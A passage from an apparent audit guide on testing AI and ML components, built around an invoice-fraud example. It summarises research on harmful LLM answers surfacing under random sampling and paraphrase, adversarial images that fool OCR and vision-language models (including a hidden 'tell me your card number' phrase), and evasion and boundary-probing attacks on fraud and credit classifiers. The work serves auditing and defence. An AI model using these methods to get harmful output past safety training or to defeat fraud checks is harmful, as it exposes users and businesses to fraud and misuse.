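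A greedy test can be very misleading if the service draws its words at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five models 313 harmful requests, without tricks to get around their safety training. They compared one greedy answer with 10,000 answers at temperature 1. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

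| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is not a failure rate, because a request that produces a harmful answer on average once in 10,000 runs has a 63% chance of being counted there. An automatic judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would give a request with only harmless answers the same chance of being counted, though the low figure for Olmo suggests that such mistakes don't explain most of the other figures. Rare harmful answers still matter for a service with millions of users. If it receives a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it will produce one a day on average.

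Estimating such small probabilities by brute force takes a lot of computing, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

As a simplified example, suppose harmful answers have a probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.2 in the altered one, and that each harmful answer gets the same weight, 0.0005. Of 500 answers from the altered model, about 100 will be harmful. Their weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives about 0.0001, the probability in the original model. With ordinary sampling, 500 runs of the original model would usually produce no harmful answers. The method needs access to the model's parameters.

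In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how temperature affects repeated safety tests. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to each of four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label changed between seeds for an average of 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

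For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. One greedy run per prompt is therefore a fairly good test of a service that uses greedy decoding. Full compliance was least common at temperature 1, possibly because the replies were less coherent, so more variation did not mean more harm in this study.

Some of the variation at temperature zero came from the judge. Larsen found 154 prompts for which one of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave identical replies five times, and the judge still gave mixed labels for nine of them. An auditor who didn't compare the replies would have attributed this variation to the model.

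*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also found that a brief test at temperature zero gave high safety scores, between about 0.77 and 0.99, but repeated runs exposed failures. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), harmful replies occurred at every temperature tested. The auditor should therefore test at the temperature the service uses and not assume that a low temperature prevents all failures.

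### The same request in other words

Greedy decoding fixes the output only for an exact prompt. Suppliers write "payment due within 30 days", "net 30" and "please pay by 14 April", and each version may lead the model to a different decision. If $u$ is what the supplier means and $P(x \mid u)$ is how often suppliers express it in the words $x$, the chance of failure is

$$q(u) = \sum_x P(x \mid u)\,p(x).$$

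Even if every $p(x)$ is 0 or 1, $q(u)$ can be anything in between. A supplier who doesn't know which wording matters would find it hard to tell such a model from component B.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured this effect with deterministic decoding. They took questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks, had a language model reword each one in several ways, and kept only rewordings that passed automatic checks for the same meaning. Then they gave the questions to 13 models. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points, but on some combinations of model and benchmark, up to 47% of questions received conflicting results across their wordings.

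Some of that conflict may be less serious than it sounds. On the factual benchmarks, "not attempted" was a separate result, so a model that answered wrongly once and declined to answer the next time counted as conflicting. People who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed that the two questions had the same meaning in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark, so a few rewordings may have changed the meaning. But stricter checks didn't change the study's conclusions.

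These conflicts don't show up in the average because errors that appear with one wording offset errors that disappear with another. That doesn't matter if the auditor wants only the failure rate and the test uses wordings as they occur in practice, but it matters a great deal to the supplier who writes "net 30". *The Wording Effect* (2026) proposes reporting the worst, original and best accuracy across rewordings of the same problems. For the invoice company, the auditor could reword the payment terms on 300 invoices without changing their meaning, and report how many decisions change.

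Rewording has an even larger effect on rare failures. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 of their harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to get around the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million, but it rose to 19% for the most dangerous rewording. The worst of 25 versions isn't typical, but with a gap this large, an auditor can conclude little from testing one version.

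They then used the estimates to forecast the worst case among new requests. If a share $F$ of requests have a failure probability below a threshold, the chance that at least one of $n$ new requests has a failure probability above it is $1 - F^n$. For example, if one request in 1,000 has a failure probability above 10%, the chance that 5,000 new requests include at least one of these is 99.3%.

Angell and colleagues estimated the risks from 30% of the reworded requests, and the resulting forecasts were accurate on the other 70%. That was probably an easy test, because a random split puts different wordings of the same request in both groups. Entirely new requests could be harder to forecast.

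### What official guidance asks for

NIST published a draft on benchmark tests for language models in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The practices are voluntary. NAAIMES built on that draft for its July guidance for outside evaluators.

NAAIMES asks evaluators to record and justify the temperature and similar settings, but doesn't require a model to give identical outputs. It warns that outputs can vary even at temperature zero. It also asks evaluators to run several trials per question, report the uncertainty, keep full logs, and make the test conditions as close as practical to those of the model's intended use.

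The variance formula favours new questions over extra trials, but evaluators often work with a fixed public benchmark and can't easily add questions. The advice to run several trials makes sense in that case, because extra trials are the only way to improve precision. NAAIMES also tells evaluators to balance the number of trials against their budget, and suggests worst-case statistics for assessing risk, since an average could hide a dangerous minority of cases.

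The guidance covers only automated tests of language models, mainly tests of their capabilities. It leaves out deliberate attacks and most of the extra problems of testing agents. The company's auditor could apply the same statistics to the text recogniser and the classifier, but would have to look elsewhere for official advice on those components.

### When the inputs change

The failure rate depends on which inputs arrive as well as on the component. Suppose the text recogniser misreads 0.5% of scanned invoices and 10% of invoices that suppliers photograph with their phones. If 5% of invoices are photographs, the overall failure rate is just under 1%. If the share of photographs rises to 30%, the failure rate becomes

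$$0.7 \times 0.5\% + 0.3 \times 10\% = 3.35\%.$$

The recogniser hasn't changed and would pass every replay, but the auditor's 95% confidence limit of 1% is no longer correct because the mix of invoices has changed.

If the auditor recorded results separately for scans and photographs, the company can update the estimate without testing again. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends modelling how often each class of input will occur in use and weighting the test results accordingly. This weighting also helps when a test set contains the wrong mix from the start, as often happens when developers collect difficult cases.

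Reweighting requires enough tests in each class. When photographs were 5% of all invoices, a random sample of 300 contained only about 15 of them. Even if the recogniser had read all 15 correctly, its failure rate on photographs could still have been as high as 18%. An auditor who expects more photographs should test several hundred and weight the results by the share expected. Reweighting can't account for failures in a class the auditor never tested, such as handwritten invoices from a new country.

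The right answer to an old input can also change. Suppose the classifier gives high fraud scores to invoices with Polish bank accounts, because the company had no Polish suppliers when it collected the training data. The company then opens an office in Warsaw. The classifier still gives an identical invoice the same score, but that score is now wrong, so $p(x)$ has gone from 0 to 1 even though the component is frozen and deterministic. The company can detect this only by continuing to check a random sample of decisions against the truth. Random samples of past invoices also give no guarantee against a fraudster who designs invoices to fool the classifier.

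### Predicting which inputs will fail

The company can use an average to estimate how many errors there will be, but knowing which invoices will produce them would be more useful. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) proposes a research programme on this problem. It defines validity as a system's performance, and predictability as how well someone can forecast that performance for a particular case.

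The paper's main example is a set of six imaginary self-driving systems, all with an average validity of 62.5%, so the average doesn't help anyone choose between them. One does worse as roads become more winding, whatever the weather, and another does worse as fog thickens. A passenger can predict how well either will do by looking at the road or the weather. Two others fail in patterns that have no simple relation to bends or fog, so the passenger can't tell which journeys are safe.

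One way to measure predictability is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of failure and the outcome, counted as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. For component B, the best possible forecast is 2% for every invoice, which scores 0.0196. For component A, someone who knows which two layouts cause the failures can forecast 100% for those and 0% for the rest, which scores 0. Someone who doesn't know the pattern can only forecast 2% each time, which scores 0.0196, the same as for component B.

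Determinism therefore makes perfect forecasts possible in principle, because the component's output involves no randomness. Whether anyone can make them in practice depends on how complicated the pattern of failures is. Zhou, Casares and colleagues account for this in their definition by measuring the best forecast available from a stated family of predictors, such as formulas with one variable. If a deterministic component's failures were scattered like the output of a hash function, an auditor could predict them no better than component B's.

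A predictable system can still be a bad one. The paper defines predictability as the accuracy with which someone can forecast whether a system is right. A program that sorts complaints into five departments and always picks a wrong one therefore has a predictability of 1 and a validity of 0. The paper gives a program that picks departments at random a predictability of only 0.20, which looks too low, since anyone who always forecast a mistake would be right 80% of the time. This accuracy is even less informative when failures are rare. Someone who never forecast a failure for component B would be right 98% of the time but would identify none of its failures.

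Predictability is useful in practice for deciding when a component should not act alone. The invoice company could train a second model to estimate the recogniser's chance of failure from image sharpness and document type, and send risky invoices to a clerk. If the clerk handled every photograph, the failure rate on the remaining invoices would be 0.5%. That rate would not change when photographs rose from 5% to 30% of the total, but the clerk would have six times as much work.

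The second model can be wrong too, particularly about types of invoice missing from both models' training data. The company should have a clerk check a random sample of the invoices that the second model rates as safe. If the clerk checks 300 and finds no errors, the failure rate in that group is probably below 1%, whether or not either model is deterministic.

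## Testing text recognition against altered documents

Testing a random sample of past invoices reveals little about how the software will handle an invoice that someone has altered to fool it. The first component such a person can reach is the text recogniser, which performs optical character recognition (OCR), the conversion of images into text. Most recognisers are trained neural networks that return the same text every time they process the same image file but can return very different text for a slightly different image. Companies still commonly treat OCR as a plain deterministic utility, like a program that opens a file.

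A supplier who wants more money can print a higher amount, so altering the pixels makes sense only if a person also looks at the invoice. The fraud works if a clerk sees €1,840 and approves it, but the software reads €7,840 and pays that. The same trick could make the software read a different bank account number.

### From a line of pixels to characters

*Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (Song and Shmatikov, 2018) describes how Tesseract, a popular open-source text recogniser, reads a page. Tesseract finds the blocks of text, cuts them into lines, and scales each line to a standard size. A neural network then processes each line. Its first layer picks out small visual features, and later layers carry information along the line, so how the network reads a character depends on the characters around it.

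For each strip three pixels wide, the network outputs a probability for each of 110 characters and for a "blank". One character usually covers several strips, so the software merges consecutive repeats and then deletes the blanks. For example, the strips 1, 1, blank, 8, 4, 4, blank, 0 become "1840". Two identical characters in a row need a blank between them, or they will be merged. If the network missed the blank between the zeros of €400, the software would output €40.

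Different sequences of symbols can give the same text, so the software has to consider their combined probability. Suppose a line has two strips, and in each the network gives "blank" a probability of 0.6 and "1" a probability of 0.4. Taking the most likely symbol in each strip gives two blanks, and so no text, with a probability of 0.36. But three sequences produce "1" (1 and 1, 1 and blank, blank and 1), and their probabilities add up to 0.64. Tesseract uses beam search, which involves no random draws. It keeps a fixed number of the most likely sequences as it moves along the line and adds together the probabilities of those that give the same text.

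Many newer recognisers are vision-language models, which take in a whole page and write out its text token by token, and they make different mistakes from older recognisers. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) ran 17 recognisers on 175 pages from the archives of the Uruguayan dictatorship. The best vision-language model got 1.72% of characters wrong on the median page, compared with 11.86% for Tesseract. However, the model's mean error rate was 11.17%, because it failed badly on a few pages.

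Vision-language models also replaced words with others that fitted the sentence but weren't on the page, and sometimes changed names. These errors barely affect the usual score, the character error rate. If a recogniser misreads only one digit of the amount on a 1,200-character invoice, its error rate is 0.08%.

### Finding the smallest change that works

To attack a recogniser, Song and Shmatikov start with an image $x$ and choose the text $t'$ that they want the software to output. They then look for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

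$$c\,L(x',t') + \|x'-x\|^2.$$

The loss $L$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the chosen text. The second term is the sum of the squared pixel changes, and the constant $c$ sets the balance between the two. Because the attacker has the network's weights, a computer can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the loss. It adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that helps, and repeats this up to 1,000 times.

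Suppose the network initially gives "€7,840" a probability of 0.0001 on an image of "€1,840", for a loss of 9.21. Raising the probability to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.11. With $c$ at 20, the value in the main experiment, that reduction outweighs any alteration whose squared changes add up to less than 182. On a scale where pixels run from −1 to 1, the squared changes that Song and Shmatikov needed for single words added up to only about 9.

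The tests covered 120 pairs of words with opposite meanings, such as "hire" and "fire", in 16 common fonts. Tesseract 4.00 alpha read the altered word as its opposite at least 90% of the time in 14 of the fonts. The lowest rate was 79%, in Courier. Another test changed "Tuesday, May 19" to "Thursday, May 21" and "5 minutes" to "50 minutes" in an email. Numbers and dates are attractive targets because the altered text still makes sense, so software that looks for odd language is unlikely to flag it.

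The errors carried over to the next component. Song and Shmatikov altered images of 250 film reviews and passed Tesseract's output to a classifier that judged whether each review was positive. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 5%. They had chosen only reviews that the classifier got right and for which they had already found word changes that fooled it. The result shows that these changes still worked when introduced through text recognition, but not that an attacker could reverse the classifier's judgment on 95% of all reviews.

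The attack had serious limits in 2018. It required full access to the recogniser, and the images didn't fool an older version of Tesseract or another program, OCRopus, which turns every pixel black or white before reading. Few images still fooled Tesseract after being printed and scanned. Song and Shmatikov showed one that did, a printed "superiority" that Tesseract read as "inferiority", but it needed changes about five times as large and looked noisy. Tesseract rejected many images with changes of that size. A fraudster could avoid this problem by emailing image files instead of sending paper invoices.

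### Attacks on newer document models

Document-understanding systems pick out fields such as the total, often by combining the recognised text with each word's position and the image itself. Nguyen Tien and Le (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, altered all three inputs and measured accuracy with the F1 score, which falls when a system misses fields or extracts wrong ones.

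On a set of forms, the strongest attack lowered the F1 score of a model called LayoutLMv3 by 29.2 points. Moving the text boxes at random instead of optimising their positions lowered it by 28.9. Optimisation mattered much more when the boxes had to overlap almost completely with the originals. Optimised shifts then lowered the score by 6.5 points and random ones by 0.5. Some of these attacks change the recogniser's output directly, which a supplier normally can't do.

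However, a supplier could send an altered image to a model that answers questions about a document without a separate text recogniser. Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested two such models, Pix2Struct and Donut, in *Counterfeit Answers*, using greedy decoding and 1,000 real invoice documents. With small changes across the whole page, the attack made Pix2Struct give a chosen wrong answer nearly 100% of the time, and Donut just under 80%. When the changes had to fit inside a small square in one corner, the rates were almost 100% for Pix2Struct and below 20% for Donut.

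Pintore and colleagues chose stock answers such as "No Answer", though they say the method would also work for amounts. They knew the question in advance and had full access to both models. The models were also fairly poor at reading these invoices to begin with. Their answers had average similarity scores of 51% and 41% when compared with the correct ones.

Han, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, hid their changes in a visible watermark that repeated the word "confidential" across the page. They optimised the shades of the pixels within the letters to disrupt the model's internal representation of the page, without targeting any particular question. The table shows how often a model failed to answer a question correctly on the watermarked page after answering it correctly on the clean page.

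| Change to the page | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary watermark | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| Watermark with random noise in the letters | 5.2% | 8.3% |
| Watermark with optimised pixels | 96.8% | 71.9% |

Both models used greedy decoding, so they would normally repeat a wrong answer if given the same page. An auditor who tested only random noise would have concluded that watermarks were a minor problem. Volunteers judged all the original text readable in about 98% of ratings for the optimised pages, compared with 99% for clean pages. The attack needed access to part of the model, although some watermarks also worked on related models.

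Making a model fail is much easier than making it output a particular text. *VisInject* (2026) describes an attempt to make models produce chosen phrases, and a judge found partial success in 17 of 6,615 cases. In one, the attackers hid the phrase "tell me your card number" in an image of a shipping bill. The model never repeated the phrase, but it described the bill as a payment receipt and invented account and bank details. For the invoice company, a failure like this might only delay a payment, but it would lose money if the model output a bank account chosen by an attacker.

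Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, tried to attack DeepSeek-OCR, a vision-language recogniser, using only the text it returned. Their program adds a random pattern to one copy of the image, subtracts it from another, and compares the two resulting texts with the original. It uses four such patterns to estimate roughly how to change the pixels. Each round takes nine requests, so 20 rounds plus one request with the clean page take 181. Some attacks on classifiers need only the final label, but a page of text has no single boundary for the attacker to cross.

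In a pilot test, none of the nine completed pages met the threshold for success, and attempts to make the model output a chosen text also failed. On a demonstration page outside the formal test, however, the model repeated one passage until the output grew from 7,775 characters to 27,411.

An alteration counted as successful only if the output's similarity to the original was at most 0.05, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Changing one digit on a page of 1,000 characters leaves the similarity at 0.999, so a successful fraud would have counted as a failure. The attempts to produce a chosen text are better evidence about fraud, but there were few of them. Sun and colleagues also hadn't yet sent the same clean page ten times to see whether the output varied by itself. With a deterministic recogniser, any change in the text must come from a change in the image.

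### When the scanner changes the numbers

Documents can change without an attacker or text recognition software. In July 2013 the computer scientist David Kriesel scanned a building plan on a Xerox office machine with text recognition switched off. He recounts in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* that some room areas in the scanned image were wrong. One had changed from 21.11 to 14.13, according to ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw*. In a table of costs, 65 had become 85.

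The cause was compression. The scanner cut the page into small patches, grouped those that looked alike, and stored one patch for each group. If it put a 6 in the same group as an 8, it could print a perfectly sharp 8 in both places. A safer version of the method also stores the differences between the patches, but Xerox's machines apparently left that step out. *The JPEG XL Image Coding System* (2025) notes that heavy compression of ordinary images leaves visible blurring, whereas these errors aren't at all obvious.

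On 7 August Rick Dastin, a Xerox vice president, told customers in *Update on Scanning Issue* that the problem did not occur with the factory settings. Kriesel then reproduced it with those settings, and on 11 August Dastin acknowledged that a software bug affected them. In a Q&A, Xerox (2013) said the documents at risk had small fonts, stray pixels or text that was hard to read. Kriesel replied that the machines had also changed small characters that were perfectly readable. The bug was eight years old and affected hundreds of thousands of machines.

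One of Kriesel's two scanners, a WorkCentre 7535, made the same errors every time, despite the word "randomly" in his title. The other, a WorkCentre 7556, produced different wrong numbers in each of three scans of the same plan. He doesn't explain the difference, but the most likely reason is scanning noise, since the paper shifts slightly and the sensor's readings vary from one scan to the next.

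Suppose the compression program treats two patches as the same if they differ by no more than 10 pixels. In one scan of a sheet, a 6 and an 8 differ by 9 pixels, so the program replaces the 6 with the 8. In the next scan they differ by 12, so the program keeps the 6. The program is deterministic, but its input has changed. An auditor who reran it on saved raw pixels would get the same digits every time, but rescanning the sheet might change them.

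This variation can help correct errors. *Using Consensus Sequence Voting to Correct OCR Errors* (Lopresti, Zhou and Zhou, 1997) reports that scanning a page three times and combining the results by vote could remove 20% to 50% of one recogniser's errors. The remaining errors evidently occurred in most of the scans. Voting would not have helped with the plan on the WorkCentre 7535, because every scan contained the same wrong numbers.

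The Xerox case also shows a weakness in replaying old decisions. If the scanner turns €1,640 into €1,840, the recogniser will correctly read €1,840 from the saved image, and every replay will match the record. The auditor can find the error only by checking the paper original or asking the supplier. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security banned this type of compression for legally significant scans in 2015. The PDF Association's *German TR RESISCAN bans lossy JBIG2 for legally significant content* reports that the ban also covers the safer version.

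### A test for the invoice company

An auditor can test the scanner and the recogniser together in five steps:

1. Collect several hundred invoices for which someone has independently confirmed the supplier, date, bank account and amount.
2. Make degraded versions of each invoice by photocopying it, photographing it with a phone, and scanning it several times.
3. Run the recogniser on every version and compare each field with the confirmed value. One wrong digit in an amount or account counts as a failure.
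4. Use the recogniser's weights to search for small changes that would produce a chosen amount or account. Add random noise of the same size to other copies for comparison, and print and rescan the altered invoices that work.
5. Pass every misread invoice through the company's other checks and count how many would still lead to a wrong payment.

A public benchmark shows why the second step matters. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,475 generated pages, including invoices, each in three versions: clean, digitally degraded, and either photographed or shared as a compressed screenshot. Models are scored out of 100 for their combined accuracy on text, formulas and tables. On average, 58 models lost 3.3 points on the digitally degraded pages and 11.6 on the photographed or shared ones.

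The best model on clean pages, TeleOCR, lost 18 points on the photographed or shared versions. Gemini 3.6 Flash ranked sixth on clean pages but lost four points and came first on the altered ones. A company that chose its model from tests on clean pages could therefore pick the wrong one for invoices that arrive as phone photographs. Newer models may lose less accuracy. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) reports a loss of 7.8 points on the same comparison, about half that of the model's predecessor. *Real5-OmniDocBench* (2026) uses a similar design with five versions of each page, including photographs of screens and pages under uneven lighting.

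Using the same invoices in each version makes the results easier to interpret. Suppose the recogniser reads the amount correctly on 194 of 200 clean scans and 182 of the photocopies, and the 12 new errors are all on invoices it read correctly when clean. If photocopying were as likely to correct an error as to cause one, the chance of all 12 changes being for the worse would be 1 in 4,096. With a deterministic recogniser, one run per image is enough, but each photocopy still needs several scans because the scanner adds variation.

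For the fourth step, the company needs a recogniser whose weights it can inspect. If the supplier of a closed recogniser won't run the search, the auditor can try images that fooled similar open models, but a clean result from this test is much weaker evidence. The company might also print and rescan emailed invoices to destroy small alterations. It would have to test whether this stops larger marks, such as Han and colleagues' watermarks, and how many extra reading errors it causes.

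### Checking the totals

The errors in the Xerox case came to light because the numbers were inconsistent. A larger room was labelled with a smaller area than the room next to it, and a column of costs that should have been in ascending order was not. Invoices can be checked in a similar way. If the €1,840 invoice lists two items at €640 and €1,200, a total of €7,840 doesn't match their sum, and the company can send the invoice to a clerk without knowing why the recogniser failed.

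To get past this check, an attacker has to change at least two numbers consistently, for example by also turning €1,200 into €7,200. That may be much harder. When Pintore and colleagues tried to force two chosen answers from the same document, their success rate with Donut fell almost to zero. With Pix2Struct it fell more gradually, so the check helps but may not stop every attack.

Errors can also agree with each other by accident. Suppose an invoice lists a single item at €640, so the total is also €640. A scanner that replaces similar patches could turn both figures into €840, and the invoice would still add up. The auditor should therefore include single-item invoices in the test.

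Checking the sums on the invoice won't reveal a changed bank account number, because none of them depend on it. International account numbers contain check digits that catch any single misread digit, but a fraudster's own account number also passes that check. The company can compare the account with the one it has on file for the supplier. It has nothing on file for a new supplier, like the one that sent the €1,840 invoice, so someone should confirm the account with the supplier, using contact details that didn't come from the invoice.

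### Keeping a failure as a test

Determinism helps most after the auditor has found a failure. The company can add the misread image file and its correct text to the tests it reruns after every software change. If the recogniser is deterministic, one run shows whether the new version still misreads that image, whereas the company would need several runs if the error appeared in only some of them.

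The company has to keep the file, because a new scan of the same paper would be a different input. To check for errors that arise in the scanner, it should also keep the paper and scan it many times.

A passed test shows only that the recogniser now reads that one image correctly. An attacker who obtains the new version can run the search again and may find another image that fools it. Determinism also helps the attacker, because a file that fools the attacker's copy of the recogniser will also fool the company's copy if both have the same configuration. This is one reason some defences add randomness.

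## Testing classical classifiers against inputs chosen to fool them

Once the recogniser has turned an invoice into text, the classifier scores it for fraud. A fraudster who wants a low score doesn't need to hide anything in the pixels, because changing the amount or date changes the classifier's input directly. The classifier is one of the older models that people often cite as easy to audit. These include logistic regression, boosted trees and support vector machines (which separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them). These models are normally deterministic once trained.

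### A credit score worked by hand

Lending is a simpler example than invoices, because applicants supply many of the fields themselves. A small lender might calculate

$$s = 30 + 10 \times (\text{income in €10,000s}) - 0.4 \times (\text{\% of card limit used}) - 12 \times (\text{missed payments})$$

and approve anyone who scores at least 40. One applicant earns €32,000, has used 60% of a €4,000 card limit and has missed one payment. The score is 30 + 32 − 24 − 12 = 26, so the lender says no.

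The applicant is 14 points short. Dividing 14 by a field's weight gives the change in that field that would flip the decision.

| Field | Change needed | How the applicant could make it |
|---|---|---|
| Income | €14,000 more | Overstate it, if the lender doesn't ask for payslips |
| Card limit used | 35 percentage points less | Repay €1,400 |
| Missed payments | None is enough, since removing the one adds only 12 points | The record is at a credit bureau, out of reach |

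An auditor can do the same sum for every applicant at once. If the lender's checks would catch anyone who overstated income by more than €5,000 or artificially cut their card use by more than 10 percentage points, nobody could gain more than 5 + 4 = 9 points. This sum proves that nobody with a true score below 31 can get a loan this way, so the auditor needs to consider only applicants between 31 and 40.

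However, the applicant can read the weights too. An honest applicant might pay off some debt and apply again. A dishonest one could borrow €1,400 from a friend, repay the card, get the loan, and run the card debt up again to pay the friend back. Their score would reach 40 even though they are no better able to repay the loan. The Court of Justice suggested telling applicants how a change in their data would affect the result, which would help both honest and dishonest applicants.

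The lender can make this trick harder and still keep its readable formula by averaging card use over the past year. A week at 25% instead of 60% would then lower the average by less than one percentage point.

### Finding the boundary without the weights

A lender that keeps its model's weights secret still reveals a little about the model with every decision. Someone who can send many applications, perhaps under false names, can find the boundary between rejection and approval by repeated halving. Suppose the lender rejects an income of €32,000 and approves one of €64,000 with the other fields unchanged. The boundary is somewhere between them, so the applicant tries the midpoint, €48,000, and is approved. The lender then rejects €40,000 and €44,000 and approves €46,000. Each answer halves the remaining range, and 15 answers narrow it to less than €1.

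A second search, on card use, would find a boundary at 25%. The two results show that 35 percentage points of card use are worth €14,000 of income, or €400 per point. If the fields of a linear score can take any value, one search per field recovers all the relative weights.

Halving works because the answers are consistent. If the lender's system gave a wrong answer at random 30% of the time, the chance of getting ten right answers in a row would be under 3%, so the search would usually end in the wrong place. The applicant could ask each question 15 times and take the majority answer, which would be right 95% of the time, but ten questions would then take 150 applications.

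Random answers would still be a poor defence for a lender. They would be unfair to honest applicants, and someone with a 30% chance of approval who applied ten times would have a 97% chance of at least one success. Limiting the number of applications and checking identities would slow the search without these drawbacks.

A change that fools a deterministic model also keeps working when it is reused. In the earlier comparison, a fraudster who found an invoice that component A always gets wrong could send a similar one every month, as long as it triggered the same error. Against component B, which fails at random, each attempt would have only a 1 in 50 chance of succeeding.

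### PDF files and handwritten digits

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013, tested attacks on classical models that detect malicious PDF files by counting keywords in the file's structure. Adding keywords to a PDF is easy, but removing them without breaking the file is hard, so the attack only added them.

A linear support vector machine almost always missed a malicious file after an attacker added 5 to 10 keywords to it. A linear model gives each keyword the same weight in every file, so the attacker's best move was to keep adding the most helpful keyword. An attacker without access to the real detector could plan the changes nearly as well using a copy trained on only 100 files, with the detector's answers as labels.

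Neural networks seemed much harder to fool because the attack's search stopped too early. The search followed the slope of the detector's score downhill, and a neural network's score can be almost flat far from the boundary. When Biggio and colleagues also steered the changes towards typical harmless files, the attack succeeded far more often. An auditor who had run only the first search would have wrongly concluded that the model was robust.

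Altered inputs often fool models other than the one they were made for. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, altered images of handwritten digits to fool a logistic regression and then tested other models on them. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the images and a decision tree 87.42%. Five different models voting together still misclassified 44.14%. Each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, so the alterations weren't tiny.

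Papernot and colleagues then attacked a digit classifier hosted by Amazon, using only its output labels. They sent it 800 images, trained a substitute model on the labels it returned, and altered new images to fool the substitute. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the altered images, compared with about 8% of ordinary ones. In separate tests, decision trees were harder to copy than other models. A neural network trained this way agreed with a tree on only about 48% of images, compared with 77% to 83% for the other types of model. However, images altered to fool other models also fooled the tree.

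*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) compared models that tell a handwritten 2 from a 6 by the smallest change to an image that would flip their answers. Boosted trees and random forests, which combine many trees trained on random samples of the data, were the easiest to fool by every measure of change the study used. Both were also very accurate. Boosted trees got 0.25% of test images wrong and logistic regression got 1.5% wrong, so choosing between them on accuracy would have meant choosing the one that was easier to fool.

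Trees are probably fragile because their scores move in jumps. Suppose the company's clerks mostly investigated invoices above €2,000, so most of the known frauds in the training data are above that amount. Of the classifier's 300 trees, 40 might then have a threshold between €1,990 and €2,010, each adding 0.02 to the raw score of invoices above its threshold. Lowering an invoice from €2,010 to €1,990 would then reduce a raw score of 0.6 to −0.2, and the fraud score would fall from 0.65 to 0.45. In the earlier logistic formula for invoices, the same €20 would change the raw score by only 0.01.

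### Attacks on financial data

A more recent attack combines halving with a ranking of the fields. Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, describe a method that needs only the model's final decisions and has four steps:

1. Rank the fields by their SHAP values, to find out which ones affect the decision most.
2. Make larger and larger random changes to the record, mostly in the important fields, until the decision flips.
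3. Halve the distance between the last record that didn't flip the decision and the first one that did, until the two are close together.
4. Move the fields back towards their original values one at a time, keeping each move only if the decision stays flipped.

On a dataset of credit card applications, the attack succeeded on 97.43% of records against logistic regression, 95.73% against a decision tree and 95.84% against XGBoost, a popular program for training boosted trees. It used at most ten rounds of changes per record, but the total number of queries was probably higher because calculating SHAP values also takes many queries.

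These rates don't show that 95% of rejected applicants could get a card. The attack used only valid values, which ruled out a negative income or an invented category but not a cleaner repayment history. It also reached 100% on finished games of tic-tac-toe, where changing a square can change who has won, and a model that then changes its answer may well be right.

Tests with random or unrestricted changes can also make a model look safer than it is. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) showed this with records from Lending Club, an American loan company. The loan amount, interest rate and term determine the monthly instalment. A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month costs $332.14 a month. If an attack lowers the amount to $9,500 without changing the instalment, the record is impossible, because the instalment should be $315.54. The lender's software could reject the record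 before it reached the model.

The study attacked an undefended neural network in three ways. The average number of valid records that changed the model's prediction was:

| How the attack treated the rules | Lending Club loans | Online card payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored them, then discarded impossible records | 3.7 | 0 |
| Repaired the record after every step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 |
| Repaired it and left alone fields the attacker can't edit | 2,832.3 | 4.3 |

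An auditor using the first method on the loans would have found almost no successful attacks and might have approved the model. The 3.7 measures how rarely a careless attack happens to produce a valid record, but a real borrower would fill in the form correctly.

The attack on loans changed about 2,830 predictions whether or not it was restricted to editing fewer fields. Without the restriction, about 27% of the altered records still broke some rule. Leaving the other fields alone removed those errors, so the attack did better with the restriction. On the card payments, the restriction stopped nearly all the attacks, because the model relied mainly on fields that a customer can't edit, such as the payment company's internal risk data.

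The figure of 2,832.3 probably overestimates fraud. Zeng and colleagues counted every changed prediction, so the total may include good loans that the attack made look bad, which no borrower would want. The figure also doesn't cover boosted trees, because they tested XGBoost only with attacks that ignored the rules. One of those attacks succeeded about 290 times against XGBoost on the loans and 2,797 times against the neural network, so trees were not the most fragile model in that test. But an attack with the rules built in might have found many more failures in both.

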